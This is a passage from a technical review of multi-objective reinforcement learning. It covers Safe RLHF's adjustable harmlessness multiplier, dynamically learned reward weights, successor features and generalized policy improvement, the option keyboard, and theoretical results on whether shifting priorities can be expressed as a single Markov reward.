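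They compared this with seven fixed weights on harmlessness, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one goal but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the adjustable multiplier when judged by GPT-4.

Seven settings over such a wide range are a coarse search, though. If the multiplier settles, a fixed weight equal to its final value should in principle favour the same policy. The multiplier's advantage may then be that it finds a good value without a search, or that changing the weight during training helps the model learn.

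After three rounds, the share of harmful answers on the test questions had fallen from 53.08 per cent to 2.45 per cent, and human judges also rated the model as more helpful. The multiplier can't explain all of this improvement, because each round included new human judgements, and from the second round researchers added questions designed to provoke harmful answers. Ranking helpfulness and safety separately also helped. Raters agreed with each other 69 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 67 per cent on safety, compared with 62 per cent when they gave one overall judgement.

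Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to be harmless, but this was too hard to enforce, so they limited the average harm instead. The average can therefore stay within the limit even if a few answers are very harmful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that the method does not formally guarantee that the trained model will meet even this limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty in place of the adjustable multiplier. Others have kept the multiplier, including *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which applies it to models that work with images as well as text.

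### Weights that follow learning progress

More recent methods adjust the weights without enforcing a limit. Models learn some goals faster than others, so fixed weights waste training on goals that a model has already mastered.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, trained language models to solve mathematics problems with correct, short and clear answers. One of their methods learns the weights from gradients. The gradient $\nabla J_i$ is the direction in which to change the network's parameters to improve goal $i$ fastest. The method gives each goal an influence score,

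$$I_i = \nabla J_i \cdot \sum_k \nabla J_k$$

which is high if the model still has a lot to learn about the goal and if learning it also helps with the others. It then multiplies each weight by $e^{\tau I_i}$, where $\tau$ is a step size, and rescales the weights to add up to 1.

Suppose a network has two parameters and the gradients are (2, 0) for accuracy, (1, 0) for clarity and (0, 1) for brevity. They add up to (3, 1), so the influence scores are 6, 3 and 1. If the weights start equal and $\tau = 0.1$, the new weights are 0.43 for accuracy, 0.32 for clarity and 0.26 for brevity. In the experiment, the weight on brevity also fell, to about 0.2, and most of the lost weight went to accuracy.

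The table compares this method with fixed equal weights under three training algorithms. Length is measured in tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces.

| Training algorithm | Weights | Accuracy | Length | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | equal | 83.0% | 861 | 0.960 |
| GRPO | learned | 83.6% | 650 | 0.980 |
| REINFORCE | equal | 76.0% | 1,336 | 0.850 |
| REINFORCE | learned | 80.2% | 1,202 | 0.868 |
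| RLOO | equal | 82.0% | 847 | 0.937 |
| RLOO | learned | 82.0% | 701 | 0.980 |

The learned weights did as well as or better than the fixed weights on every measure, and training reached its best results about six steps sooner on average, out of roughly 70. The result was less clear against other fixed weights. Under RLOO, for example, a setting that favoured short, clear answers reached an accuracy of 83.0 per cent.

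A second method by Lu and colleagues keeps the user's weights and multiplies the total reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which is larger when the latest version of the model has increased the hypervolume. This changes how strongly the model learns, but not the rate at which it trades one goal for another. Under GRPO, the factor may have no effect at all, because standard GRPO compares several answers to the same question and divides the differences in reward by their spread, which cancels any factor common to all the answers. If Lu and colleagues used the standard version, some of the gains they report for this method under GRPO may be chance variation between runs.

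*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses a signal that takes less computation than gradients. It divides each reward's standard deviation within a batch of answers by its mean, and sets the weights in proportion to the results. A reward that is almost the same for every answer gets a low weight, because the remaining differences are mostly noise.

Suppose one reward is 1 for an answer in the correct format and 0 otherwise. If 1 per cent of the answers have the correct format, the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean is about 10. It falls to 1 when half of them do, and to 0.1 at 99 per cent. The weight therefore drops as the model learns the format, much as hunger drops during a meal. But if no answer has the correct format, the standard deviation is zero and so is the weight, even though the model is then furthest from the goal.

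He and colleagues trained two small language models to use software tools. Their method achieved higher overall accuracy than fixed weights in all four comparisons, by 0.08 to 1.04 percentage points. The results are averages over four evaluation runs, and the smallest gains could easily be due to chance.

Both methods measure what a model can usefully learn next, which is different from what matters most. In the method of He and colleagues, the designer keeps the two separate by multiplying the method's weights by fixed priorities. The gradient method of Lu and colleagues has no such priorities, and it tends to lower the weight of a goal that conflicts with the others, however important it is. It also helps least when goals compete. Lu and colleagues report only limited gains on two further models, where shorter answers were less accurate.

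### What still changes after training

For most of these methods, the weights play no further part once training ends:

| Method | What raises a weight | Does it change in the finished agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier with PID control (Stooke and colleagues) | a cost above its limit | no |
| Multipliers as inputs (Calvo-Fullana and colleagues) | time owed to a region | yes, after every block of steps |
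| Bandit algorithm (Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues) | high scores in recent games | yes, between games |
| Safe RLHF (Dai and colleagues) | average harm above its limit | no |
| Gradient-based weights (Lu and colleagues) | a goal with much left to learn that helps the others | no |
| Weights from the spread of rewards (He and colleagues) | uneven results within a batch | no |

A language model trained with Safe RLHF can still refuse one request and help with the next, even though its trade-off no longer changes. Its response depends on the request, just as the agent on the path turned to the pond when the bush was too far away.

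Even a language model's trade-off between goals can change after training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) balances reward against cost while the model generates text, without changing its trained parameters. An agent can also learn to choose new weights from moment to moment, as the option keyboard does with separately learned skills.

Of the methods in the table, only the monitoring agent changes its weights during a task because it has neglected something. But it can do this only for requirements it has trained on. If a third region needed visits, the agent's network would have no input for another multiplier and would not have been trained to respond to one.

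## Can goals learned separately be recombined in a new situation?

The monitoring agent had to practise with many settings of its multipliers before it could respond to them. An agent can practise less if it learns a few policies, records what each one leads to, and recombines them when priorities change. In *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours*, Barreto, Hou and colleagues (2020) compare this to cooking, since someone who can already chop and stir doesn't start from nothing with each new recipe.

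### Successor features

Suppose the reward at each step is a weighted sum of *features*, which are measurable aspects of what just happened, such as the amount of food eaten and water drunk:

$$r = \mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol\phi = w_1\phi_1 + w_2\phi_2 + \dots$$

For any fixed policy $\pi$, the Q-value is the expected total of these rewards, with later ones discounted. The weights are the same at every step, so they can be moved outside the sum:

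$$Q^\pi_{\mathbf{w}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol\phi_1 + \gamma\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol\phi_2 + \dots] = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbb{E}[\boldsymbol\phi_1 + \gamma\,\boldsymbol\phi_2 + \dots] = \mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol\psi^\pi(s,a)$$

The vector $\boldsymbol\psi^\pi(s,a)$ contains the policy's *successor features*. Each entry is the expected discounted total of one feature if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues developed successor features in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016), building on Peter Dayan's earlier idea of predicting future visits to states. Because $\boldsymbol\psi^\pi$ doesn't include the weights, the agent can compute the policy's value under new weights by multiplying each entry by its new weight and adding the results, without any new experience.

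New weights can make an itemised agent's estimates wrong, because they change how the agent will act later. Successor features avoid this problem because each estimate is for a fixed policy. For example, an agent's estimate of how much water its food-seeking policy brings is still correct when only water counts.

The agent can learn successor features with ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms, treating each feature as a reward. If nobody gives it the weights, it can estimate them by fitting a weighted sum of the features to the rewards it receives. Barreto and colleagues say the formula could describe an animal's changing desire for food and water, or a factory whose products vary in price.

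### Choosing among stored policies

The agent still has to decide what to do under the new weights. In *generalized policy improvement* (GPI), it scores every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest score:

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i\ \mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol\psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

Suppose an agent has learned one policy for food and one for water. It comes to a junction where the successor features, listed as (food, water), are:

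| Stored policy | Going left | Going right |
|---|---|---|
| Food policy | (5, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Water policy | (0, 1) | (1, 5) |

The entry (1, 1) means the agent can expect 1 unit of each if it goes right and then follows the food policy. The next table gives the higher of the two policies' scores for each direction.

| Weights on food and water | Best score for left | Best score for right | Choice |
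|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 2.5 | 3 | right |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 4 | 1.8 | left |
| (1, −1) | 5 | 0 | left |

In the last row, the agent should now avoid water, perhaps because it is polluted. Neither policy was trained with a negative weight on water, but the stored totals include the water each policy would bring, so the agent can penalize each policy for it.

The *GPI theorem* guarantees that an agent choosing in this way does at least as well as it would by following any one of its stored policies, whatever the starting state:

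$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) \ge \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

To see why, imagine that the agent uses GPI for one step and then commits to whichever stored policy gave the highest score. It does at least as well as it would by following any single stored policy from the start, because that policy's action was among those it compared. By the same reasoning, using GPI for a second step before committing can't lower its value, and neither can any further delay. Discounting makes distant rewards negligible, so the guarantee also holds for an agent that never commits.

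GPI can even find a route that none of the stored policies would take. Suppose three paths lead to 10 units of food, 10 units of water, and a clearing with 6 units of each, and the agent can't turn back. The food policy would take the first path and the water policy the second. But the totals for the path to the clearing are (6, 6) under both policies, so with equal weights the agent goes to the clearing, for a score of 6 rather than 5. (Discounting is left out here and in the later examples.)

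### When GPI misses the best policy

Now suppose the clearing lies beyond a second junction, where the agent can also turn off towards 8 units of food or 8 units of water. The food policy would turn off for the food and the water policy for the water, so their totals for the middle path are (8, 0) and (0, 8). With equal weights, the middle path scores 4 and the other paths score 5 each, so the agent misses the clearing. Neither stored policy goes to the clearing, so the totals at the first junction don't include what is there.

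Barreto and colleagues prove a limit on how much an agent can lose in this way, compared with the best policy for its current weights:

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max}\,\min_j \lVert\mathbf{w}-\mathbf{w}_j\rVert + \epsilon\Big)$$

Here $\phi_{\max}$ is the greatest length of a feature vector, $\mathbf{w}_j$ are the weights for which the agent has stored best policies, and $\epsilon$ is the largest error in its estimated values. The potential loss is therefore small if the agent has already solved a similar task.

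The limit is loose, though. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\phi_{\max} = 1$ and no errors, an agent that knows the best policy for weights of (0.45, 0.55) can lose at most 1.4 when the weights change to (0.5, 0.5). If it knows only the policies for pure food and pure water, the limit rises to 14.1. If the features are never negative, the agent can earn at most about 7.1, so this limit guarantees nothing.

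The method did well on new weights when Barreto and colleagues tested it in a simulated building with four rooms and three classes of objects. The agent had to collect objects with positive rewards, avoid those with negative ones, and reach a goal. The rewards for the classes changed every 20,000 steps, making 250 tasks in total. Agents with successor features earned more than twice as much on average as an agent that reused old policies by a different method, and that agent earned about twice as much as one using plain Q-learning. The successor-feature agents that had to learn the features from the rewards in the first 20 tasks also did well.

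In a second test, a simulated robot arm practised reaching four targets and also improved at reaching eight others. But its features were the distances to all twelve targets, so the eight other goals were new weightings of quantities it had tracked throughout training.

### Two names for the same problem

An agent can avoid missing the clearing by storing a better set of policies. In their 2022 work on optimistic linear support, Alegre and colleagues showed that multi-objective researchers already had a suitable set. If a designer treats each feature as the reward for one goal, a policy's successor features are exactly its multi-objective Q-vector. Finding good policies for every weighting of the features is therefore the same problem as multi-objective learning with a linear utility.

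An agent can solve this by storing a convex coverage set, which is a set of policies that includes an optimal one for every weighted sum of the goals. For any new weighted sum, generalized policy improvement (GPI) does at least as well as the best policy in the set, so it is optimal.

GPI can sometimes work with fewer policies. In Deep Sea Treasure, Alegre and colleagues stored three policies, and GPI recovered the rest of the convex coverage set from them. They also trained agents to control a robot arm, then changed the weights unpredictably every 10,000 steps. An agent that used GPI with their policies always matched or outperformed its competitors. An ordinary deep Q-learning agent, which had to keep relearning its values, struggled to adapt.

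The equivalence doesn't hold for nonlinear utilities. An agent using generalized policy improvement (GPI) also acts as if its weights will stay fixed for the rest of the task, so the method is poorly suited to an agent whose needs change on the way to food.

### The option keyboard

*The Option Keyboard* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2021) lets a second learner change the weights during a task. It compares basic skills to piano keys and weighted combinations of skills to chords. Ordinary GPI keeps the weights fixed, which corresponds to holding a single chord.

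The method works as follows:

1. The agent learns a few skills, each for one feature, and stores the successor features of every skill. It also learns when a skill should end.
2. A learned *meta-policy*, the "player", observes the situation and chooses a set of weights.
3. The agent uses GPI with those weights until ending the skill scores higher than carrying on.
4. The player receives the task's reward for that stretch and chooses new weights.

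The player learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, but it chooses weights instead of actions. This is often easier than learning every movement, because the same weights can be used for many steps.

Barreto and colleagues tested the keyboard in a foraging task with two nutrients and three types of food. The agent had to keep both nutrients within certain limits. Their levels fell at every step, so the value of each food changed even when the agent ate nothing. The agent learned one skill per nutrient, and the player could give each nutrient a weight of 1 (seek it), 0 (ignore it) or −1 (avoid it). Ten nutrients would give $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ combinations of weights, far too many to learn as separate skills.

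They compared this player with one limited to the two basic skills and with an agent that had no skills. The target nutrient levels strongly affected which of these two did better. The keyboard could produce useful behaviour even where the basic skills were of little use on their own.

In another test, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk in three directions and then had to reach a target that kept moving. By combining these skills, the robot could also walk in the directions in between. GPI outperformed a method that adds the skills' own values. Adding them is much the same mistake that left an agent bumping into a wall below the treasure.

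A player can also prepare for a change in priorities. At the fork where only food counted at first but only water would count on arrival, an agent using GPI with the current weights would go left, as the conditioned network did. A player that learns from the rewards the agent actually receives could choose the weights (0, 1) in advance and send the agent right, if it could observe whatever predicts the change.

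The weights a player chooses therefore need not reflect what the agent currently gains from each goal. The player can even weight food and water as though they were harmful for one step, so that the agent gets more of both later. With only the food and water policies stored, the player can choose weights of (−1, −1) at the first junction. The middle path then scores −8 and the other two −10, so the agent takes the middle path. At the second junction the player switches to (1, 1), and the agent goes to the clearing beyond it.

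### Finding the right set of skills

If the agent had learned only the policy for equal weights, which goes to the clearing, it would not have needed this manoeuvre. That policy's totals at the first junction are (10, 0), (6, 6) and (0, 10), so the agent could choose correctly for any weights on food and water without storing all three policies in the convex coverage set.

Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*, present an algorithm that searches for such economical sets. In their version of the keyboard, the meta-policy $\omega$ receives the state and the task's weights $\mathbf{w}$, and can choose new weights at every step:

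$$\pi(s,\mathbf{w}) \in \arg\max_a \max_i\ \boldsymbol\psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)\cdot\omega(s,\mathbf{w})$$

If $\omega$ always returns $\mathbf{w}$ unchanged, this is ordinary GPI. The algorithm, called Option Keyboard Basis (OKB), builds the set of stored policies in a loop:

1. It trains one policy, for example with equal weights.
2. It trains the meta-policy on the corner weights, as optimistic linear support does with ordinary policies. It repeats this with any new corners until none remain.
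3. It checks for corner weights whose best policy the keyboard can't produce. If some action would still earn more than the trained meta-policy's choice, the stored policies can't express what the task needs.
4. It trains a new policy for one such set of weights, removes any redundant ones and returns to step 2. If the check finds nothing missing, it stops.

In the example with the clearing, OKB would stop after the first policy. Alegre and colleagues prove that the finished keyboard can produce a best policy for every weighted sum, and that it never stores more policies than a convex coverage set contains. The proof assumes that each training run finds the best policy available to it. A task with separate corridors might offer no saving, because a policy for one corridor may not help in another.

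The keyboard can also express policies outside the convex coverage set, such as policy B, which divided the day between bush and pond. A meta-policy could produce B by putting all the weight on food until midday and all of it on water afterwards, as long as the state includes the time of day. Alegre and colleagues prove that choosing weights by state in this way works for any task, including a nonlinear one, if the best action in every state is also the best action for some weighted sum.

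This condition can fail when a single choice determines the outcome. Suppose four paths lead directly to (10, 0), (0, 10), (0, 0) and (4, 4), and the agent wants (4, 4). That vector is an average of the other three, in shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Under any weights, even negative ones, its score is therefore the same average of their scores and can't be higher than all three. Alegre and colleagues use a similar four-way choice to prove that the keyboard can't solve every nonlinear task.

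In one nonlinear task, an agent in a grid with two types of item had to collect every item of one type before touching the other. OKB solved it, as did an earlier method that took longer, but an agent learning from scratch failed. OKB reused its stored policies but had to train a new meta-policy for this reward. It can solve tasks defined by new weighted sums without further training, but not new nonlinear tasks.

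Alegre and colleagues compared OKB with their 2022 method, which uses plain GPI, on weighted sums of goals. They ran each method 15 times with the same total amount of training. OKB had to spend half of its training on its meta-policy, which left it half as much as the 2022 method had for learning the stored policies. In Minecart, OKB came close to the best possible performance with two or three policies. In a task where a robot arm had to move a block, OKB's lead over the 2022 method grew as the number of target locations rose from two to eight.

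The weights also changed within a single episode of a driving task, where the agent should go fast and stay in the right-hand lane. While that lane was occupied, the meta-policy's weights stayed nearly constant and the agent accelerated. After ten steps the weights shifted, and the agent switched to a different stored policy and moved right. Ten steps later it switched back to the first policy and accelerated again.

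### New weights, new states and new goals

A "new situation" can mean unfamiliar weights on familiar goals, an unfamiliar environment, or a goal that none of the agent's features measures. The results so far concern new weights, and the methods handle these well, except that OKB's guarantee doesn't cover negative weights. For example, a policy trained to reach food may wade through a stream because water didn't affect its reward during training. If water becomes harmful, the agent can calculate the penalty for wading, but it may have no stored policy that goes around the stream.

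Goals learned separately are harder to recombine in unfamiliar states. The GPI theorem allows for errors in the agent's value estimates, but its guarantee weakens as the largest error in any state grows. An unfamiliar state may produce a very large error, and choosing the action with the highest estimated value favours whichever policy the agent overrates most. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of agents that had mastered the video game *Breakout* but failed when the paddle was moved by a few pixels.

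The environment may also respond differently to the same actions, for example when a drone meets stronger wind. Ordinary successor features become wrong in that case, because the same policy now leads somewhere else. Nikulski and colleagues therefore add a second set of weights, $\mathbf{p}$, which describes the environment as a mixture of basic types, such as calm and windy. The value of an action becomes

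$$Q = \mathbf{p}^{\top}\boldsymbol\tau\,\mathbf{w}$$

where $\boldsymbol\tau$ is a table with a row for each type of environment and a column for each feature. The agent can then adjust to new priorities and new conditions together. If it learned the table under other conditions, however, the formula applies the new ones only to the next step. Nikulski and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting loss, which grows with the difference between the conditions.

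They tested this in a grid world, using combinations of rewards and conditions that the agent had not met in training:

| Method | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|
| Robust successor features | 93.6% |
| Same network, only conditions varied in training | 91.3% |
| Same network, only rewards varied in training | 86.8% |
| Earlier successor-feature network | 86.7% |

Most of the improvement came from practising under varied conditions. This is progress on unfamiliar environments, but only on those that mix known types. An environment where a rockfall has blocked a path might not be such a mixture.

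None of these methods can handle a goal that the agent's features don't capture. An agent that tracks only food and water can't represent a desire for warmth, whatever weights it uses. According to *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent can revalue a policy for any task in the "span" of its features, meaning any reward that is a weighted sum of them.

*Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a way to relax the assumption that reward is a weighted sum of features. The agent estimates how often each combination of features will occur, with later occurrences discounted, and can give each combination its own reward. For example, it could reward a place with both food and water but give no reward for either alone, which no weighted sum can do. But the features stay the same across tasks, so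 the agent would still have no feature for warmth.

To pursue warmth, the agent would need a new feature and would have to learn from experience how much warmth each stored policy brings. The rats had at least learned beforehand that salt followed the lever. An artificial agent whose designer had not included salt as a feature would have had no salt prediction to revalue.

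## Can shifting weights always be rewritten as one fixed reward?

A designer can describe an agent's growing thirst in two ways. One is that the agent's weight on water has risen. The other is that the agent has a fixed reward function, which gives more reward for a drink when the agent is thirsty, and only its state has changed. If the second description is always available, an agent with shifting priorities may be just an ordinary agent with one goal and a more detailed state.

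Shifting weights can be rewritten as one fixed reward for many goals, as long as the state includes whatever makes the weights shift, but for some goals this is impossible no matter how much the state includes.

### Putting the weights into the state

Suppose an agent is either hungry, with weights of (0.8, 0.2) on food and water, or thirsty, with weights of (0.2, 0.8). Eating brings a reward vector of (1, 0) and drinking brings (0, 1). The designer adds the current weights to the state, which makes it an augmented state, and defines the reward as the weighted sum at that moment:

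$$R(s,\mathbf{w},a) = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(s,a)$$

This gives a table of rewards that never changes:

| | Eating | Drinking |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Thirsty | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Becoming thirsty moves the agent from the first row to the second, much as walking moves it from one place to another. Ordinary Q-learning can handle this if the state also includes whatever determines how the weights will change next.

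The table can even be written as a weighted sum with fixed weights. Mertens and colleagues point out that any reward that depends on the state is a weighted sum of features if every state has its own feature, which is 1 when the agent is in that state and 0 otherwise. The weight on each feature is the reward for that state. The example needs only four features, which are eating while hungry (weight 0.8), drinking while hungry (0.2), eating while thirsty (0.2) and drinking while thirsty (0.8). If hunger and thirst each had 11 levels, the designer would need 242 features, even though the agent would still have only two needs.

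This rewriting can change how the agent plans. An agent that maximises the fixed table takes its future weights into account, so it would avoid the conditioned network's mistake at the fork. It could also gain by letting a need build up, as the agents in the four rooms did.

### Paying for changes in utility

With a nonlinear utility function, the designer can instead add the rewards collected so far to the state, and pay the agent the amount by which its utility has just changed. In the two-finds problem, where utility is the smaller of the day's food and water totals, the payments are:

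| First find | Second find | Payment for the first | Payment for the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| food | food | 0 | 0 |
| food | water | 0 | 1 |
| water | food | 0 | 1 |
| water | water | 0 | 0 |

When the second find is water, the reward is 1 if the first find was food and 0 if it was water. Once the state includes the first find, the rule for calculating the reward never changes.

The method works because the intermediate utilities cancel out. If $\mathbf{z}_t$ is the total collected before step $t$, the payments over an episode of $T$ steps add up to

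$$[u(\mathbf{z}_1)-u(\mathbf{z}_0)] + [u(\mathbf{z}_2)-u(\mathbf{z}_1)] + \dots + [u(\mathbf{z}_T)-u(\mathbf{z}_{T-1})] = u(\mathbf{z}_T)-u(\mathbf{z}_0)$$

The starting utility $u(\mathbf{z}_0)$ is the same for every policy, so the policy with the highest average total reward also has the highest average final utility, which is the ESR criterion.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues, in *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for tasks with a fixed number of steps. They include discounting by dividing each payment by the discount that will later apply to it:

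$$R = \gamma^{-t}\,[\,u(\mathbf{z}_{t+1})-u(\mathbf{z}_t)\,]$$

Their algorithm generates a varied set of utility functions and trains a policy for each. Because each policy has a single reward, standard methods such as PPO work without modification. One drawback is that the division can make late rewards very large. With a discount factor of 0.9, the formula multiplies a change in utility after 100 steps by nearly 38,000.

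When the goal is rewritten as one fixed reward, the falling effective weight on food becomes a smaller reward for each additional unit the agent eats. If utility is the square root of the food eaten, the first four units add 1, 0.41, 0.32 and 0.27. One observer could say that the agent's weight on food is falling, and another could say that it has a fixed reward for increasing the square root of the food eaten.

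### What does the new reward have to reproduce?

These constructions support the *reward hypothesis*, Richard Sutton's claim that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single reward. Whether this is true depends partly on what counts as capturing a goal with a reward.

One standard, which is easy to meet, is that the reward makes a particular policy the best. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that this is always possible for a deterministic policy that depends only on the present state. A designer could give the agent a reward of 1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else, so even a thermostat would count as maximising a reward.

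In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues set stricter standards. They consider tasks where the reward must separate a set of acceptable policies from the rest, rank policies in a given order, or rank sequences of events in a given order. They prove that, for each kind of task, there are cases that no *Markov reward* can express. A Markov reward depends only on the present state, the action and perhaps the next state.

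A version of one of their examples needs only two choices. Suppose an agent chooses food or water in the morning and again in the evening, and it mustn't choose the same thing twice. If the state records only the time of day, a fixed reward has four values: one each for food and water in the morning, and one each for food and water in the evening. The two acceptable plans together include each value exactly once, and so do the two unacceptable plans. Both pairs therefore have the same total, so the unacceptable plans can't both score lower than the acceptable ones. If the state also records the morning's choice, a fixed reward can penalize repeating it.

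Abel and colleagues also provide efficient algorithms that construct a suitable Markov reward for a given task or report that there is none.

Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly, because an algorithm often can't find the best policy for a complex task and the reward then has to guide it correctly among the others. They consider goals that depend on the average returns of several rewards, as under SER, and prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if the goal is equivalent to a weighted sum of those returns. This rules out lexicographic order, thresholds and the smaller of two averages, except in degenerate cases such as one return always being the smallest.

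The theorem assumes a fixed definition of the state, but it holds for any definition. Even if a designer added the agent's past rewards to the state, these goals still could not be rewritten as one fixed reward.

In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) use the same standard to compare 17 ways of specifying a goal. One of them, the *reward machine*, resembles shifting priorities. It has a limited number of internal states, such as "hungry" and "thirsty". Events in the environment move it between states and determine which reward function applies. Subramani and colleagues prove that reward machines can express some goals that a nonlinear function of a single average return can't, and vice versa. They argue that no method on their list is both more expressive than the rest and easy to optimise.

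### When memory helps and when it doesn't

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, identify exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They represent a goal as a set of preferences among possible histories, including gambles between histories, and prove that such a reward exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. The first four are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms:

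- **Completeness:** for any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** a preference for A over B survives mixing each of them, in the same proportion, with a third prospect.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

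The fifth condition concerns time. If the same event $t$ comes before two possible futures, it may shrink the difference in value between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$, but it can't reverse the preference. The utility of a history then has the form

$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $h$ is everything after the event. The two-finds problem breaks this condition. After finding food, the agent should prefer water next, and after finding water, it should prefer food.

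If preferences meet the first four conditions but not the fifth, a reward can still express them if it equals the change in utility after each event, calculated from the agent's complete history. Bowling and colleagues consider this version of the hypothesis trivially true, but warn that a limited agent or designer may be unable to compute the reward. Often a summary of the history, such as the day's totals, is enough.

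If preferences violate independence, letting the reward depend on the agent's entire history doesn't help. Under SER, when utility was the smaller average, tossing a coin each day to choose between the bush and the pond scored 5, while staying at either place scored 0. Under any reward, the coin-tosser's average reward would be halfway between the averages for staying at the bush and staying at the pond, so it couldn't be higher than both.

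Limits on averages cause the same problem. Suppose the goal is as much food as possible, with at least 3 units of water on average:

| Prospect | Average food and water | Meets the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| A (all day at the bush) | (10, 0) | no |
| B (divided day) | (4, 4) | yes |
| Coin toss between A and C (all day at the pond) | (5, 5) | yes |
| Coin toss between B and C | (2, 7) | yes |

B is better than A because A breaks the limit. But if we mix each with C, both mixtures meet the limit, and the one containing A is better because it has more food. Bowling and colleagues find the same reversal in a small problem with two actions.

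The obstacle disappears if the average is over one agent's own experience. A designer could treat a year as one episode and reward changes in the utility of the year's running totals. The agent would then have a reason to alternate between bush and pond. This doesn't work if the average is over many separate agents, because each agent experiences only its own good and bad days.

### Risk

An agent might prefer a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Skalse and Abate use this example to explain risk aversion, which economists often represent with a curved utility function. With a square-root function, the guaranteed reward has a utility of 2.24 and the gamble has an average utility of 1.66. Skalse and Abate show that a Markov reward defined on the original states generally can't express such a function of the return. The designer can instead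 add the total reward so far to the state and reward changes in utility.

Distributional dynamic programming is a planning method that tracks the whole distribution of returns rather than just the average. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) shows that it can optimise any expected utility in tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, if the state includes the rewards so far.

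Penalties for variance are harder to rewrite as one fixed reward. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose the score is the average total minus three times its variance. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, for a score of 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, for a score of 1, so the agent has to remember the first reward to get the higher score.

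Bowling and colleagues say that adding the first reward to the state solves the problem. This does let a Markov reward make the right policy optimal, but it doesn't make variance penalties behave like rewards in general. With the same penalty, a certain total of 1 scores 1 and a certain total of 3 scores 3. A coin toss between them averages 2 with a variance of 1, so it scores −1. Under a reward, the coin toss's score would have to fall between the scores of the two certain totals.

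### Patience for work and impatience for play

An agent whose goals have different discount factors *has* to shift its weights to keep to its plans, as the delayed offer of food and shock showed. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Silviu Pitis describes an agent that can either work or play each day. A day of play is worth 0.5 and a day of work 0.3, but play has a discount factor of 0.5 and work has one of 0.9. On the first day, the agent values its plans as follows:

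| Plan | Value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent therefore plays today and intends to start working tomorrow. But tomorrow it faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again. It keeps postponing work and ends up following the worst plan in the table.

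To keep to its original plan, the agent can multiply each goal's weight by that goal's discount factor at the end of each day. The weights start at 1 and fall to 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work on the second day. Working from then on is worth $0.9 \times 3 = 2.70$, while playing one more day first is worth $0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68$, so the agent works.

Pitis proves that if the goals can have different discount factors, no Markov reward defined on the original states can, in general, combine them while meeting Harsanyi's conditions and keeping the agent's plans consistent over time. Adding one number per goal to the state, to record how far that goal's weight has fallen, makes a fixed reward possible again.

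The agent's first-day priorities then govern the rest of its life, which is a problem if its priorities really change. Pitis suggests updating the weights each day to a mixture of the inherited weights and the current priorities. He tests this with an agent that comes to value an occasional day of play during its first ten days:

| Share given to inherited weights | What the agent does | Value by first-day standards |
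|---|---|---|
| 0 | plays for 5 days, then every tenth day | 2.635 |
| 0.9 | plays once, works for 14 days, then plays every tenth day | 3.105 |
| 1 | plays once, then always works | 3.200 |

With a share of 0.9, the agent gets nearly the best value by its original standards and still adapts to its new priorities, whereas with a share of 1 its behaviour never reflects those priorities.

### What a larger state costs

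Including the complete history in the state makes the number of possible states enormous. With 3 places and 2 actions, the formula Pitis uses for the rough number of histories gives $5^{10}$, or nearly 10 million, after ten steps. Recording only totals requires far fewer states. If the food and water totals can each range from 0 to 10, the agent needs to distinguish 363 combinations of place and totals, or 3,630 if it also has to track the ten time steps.

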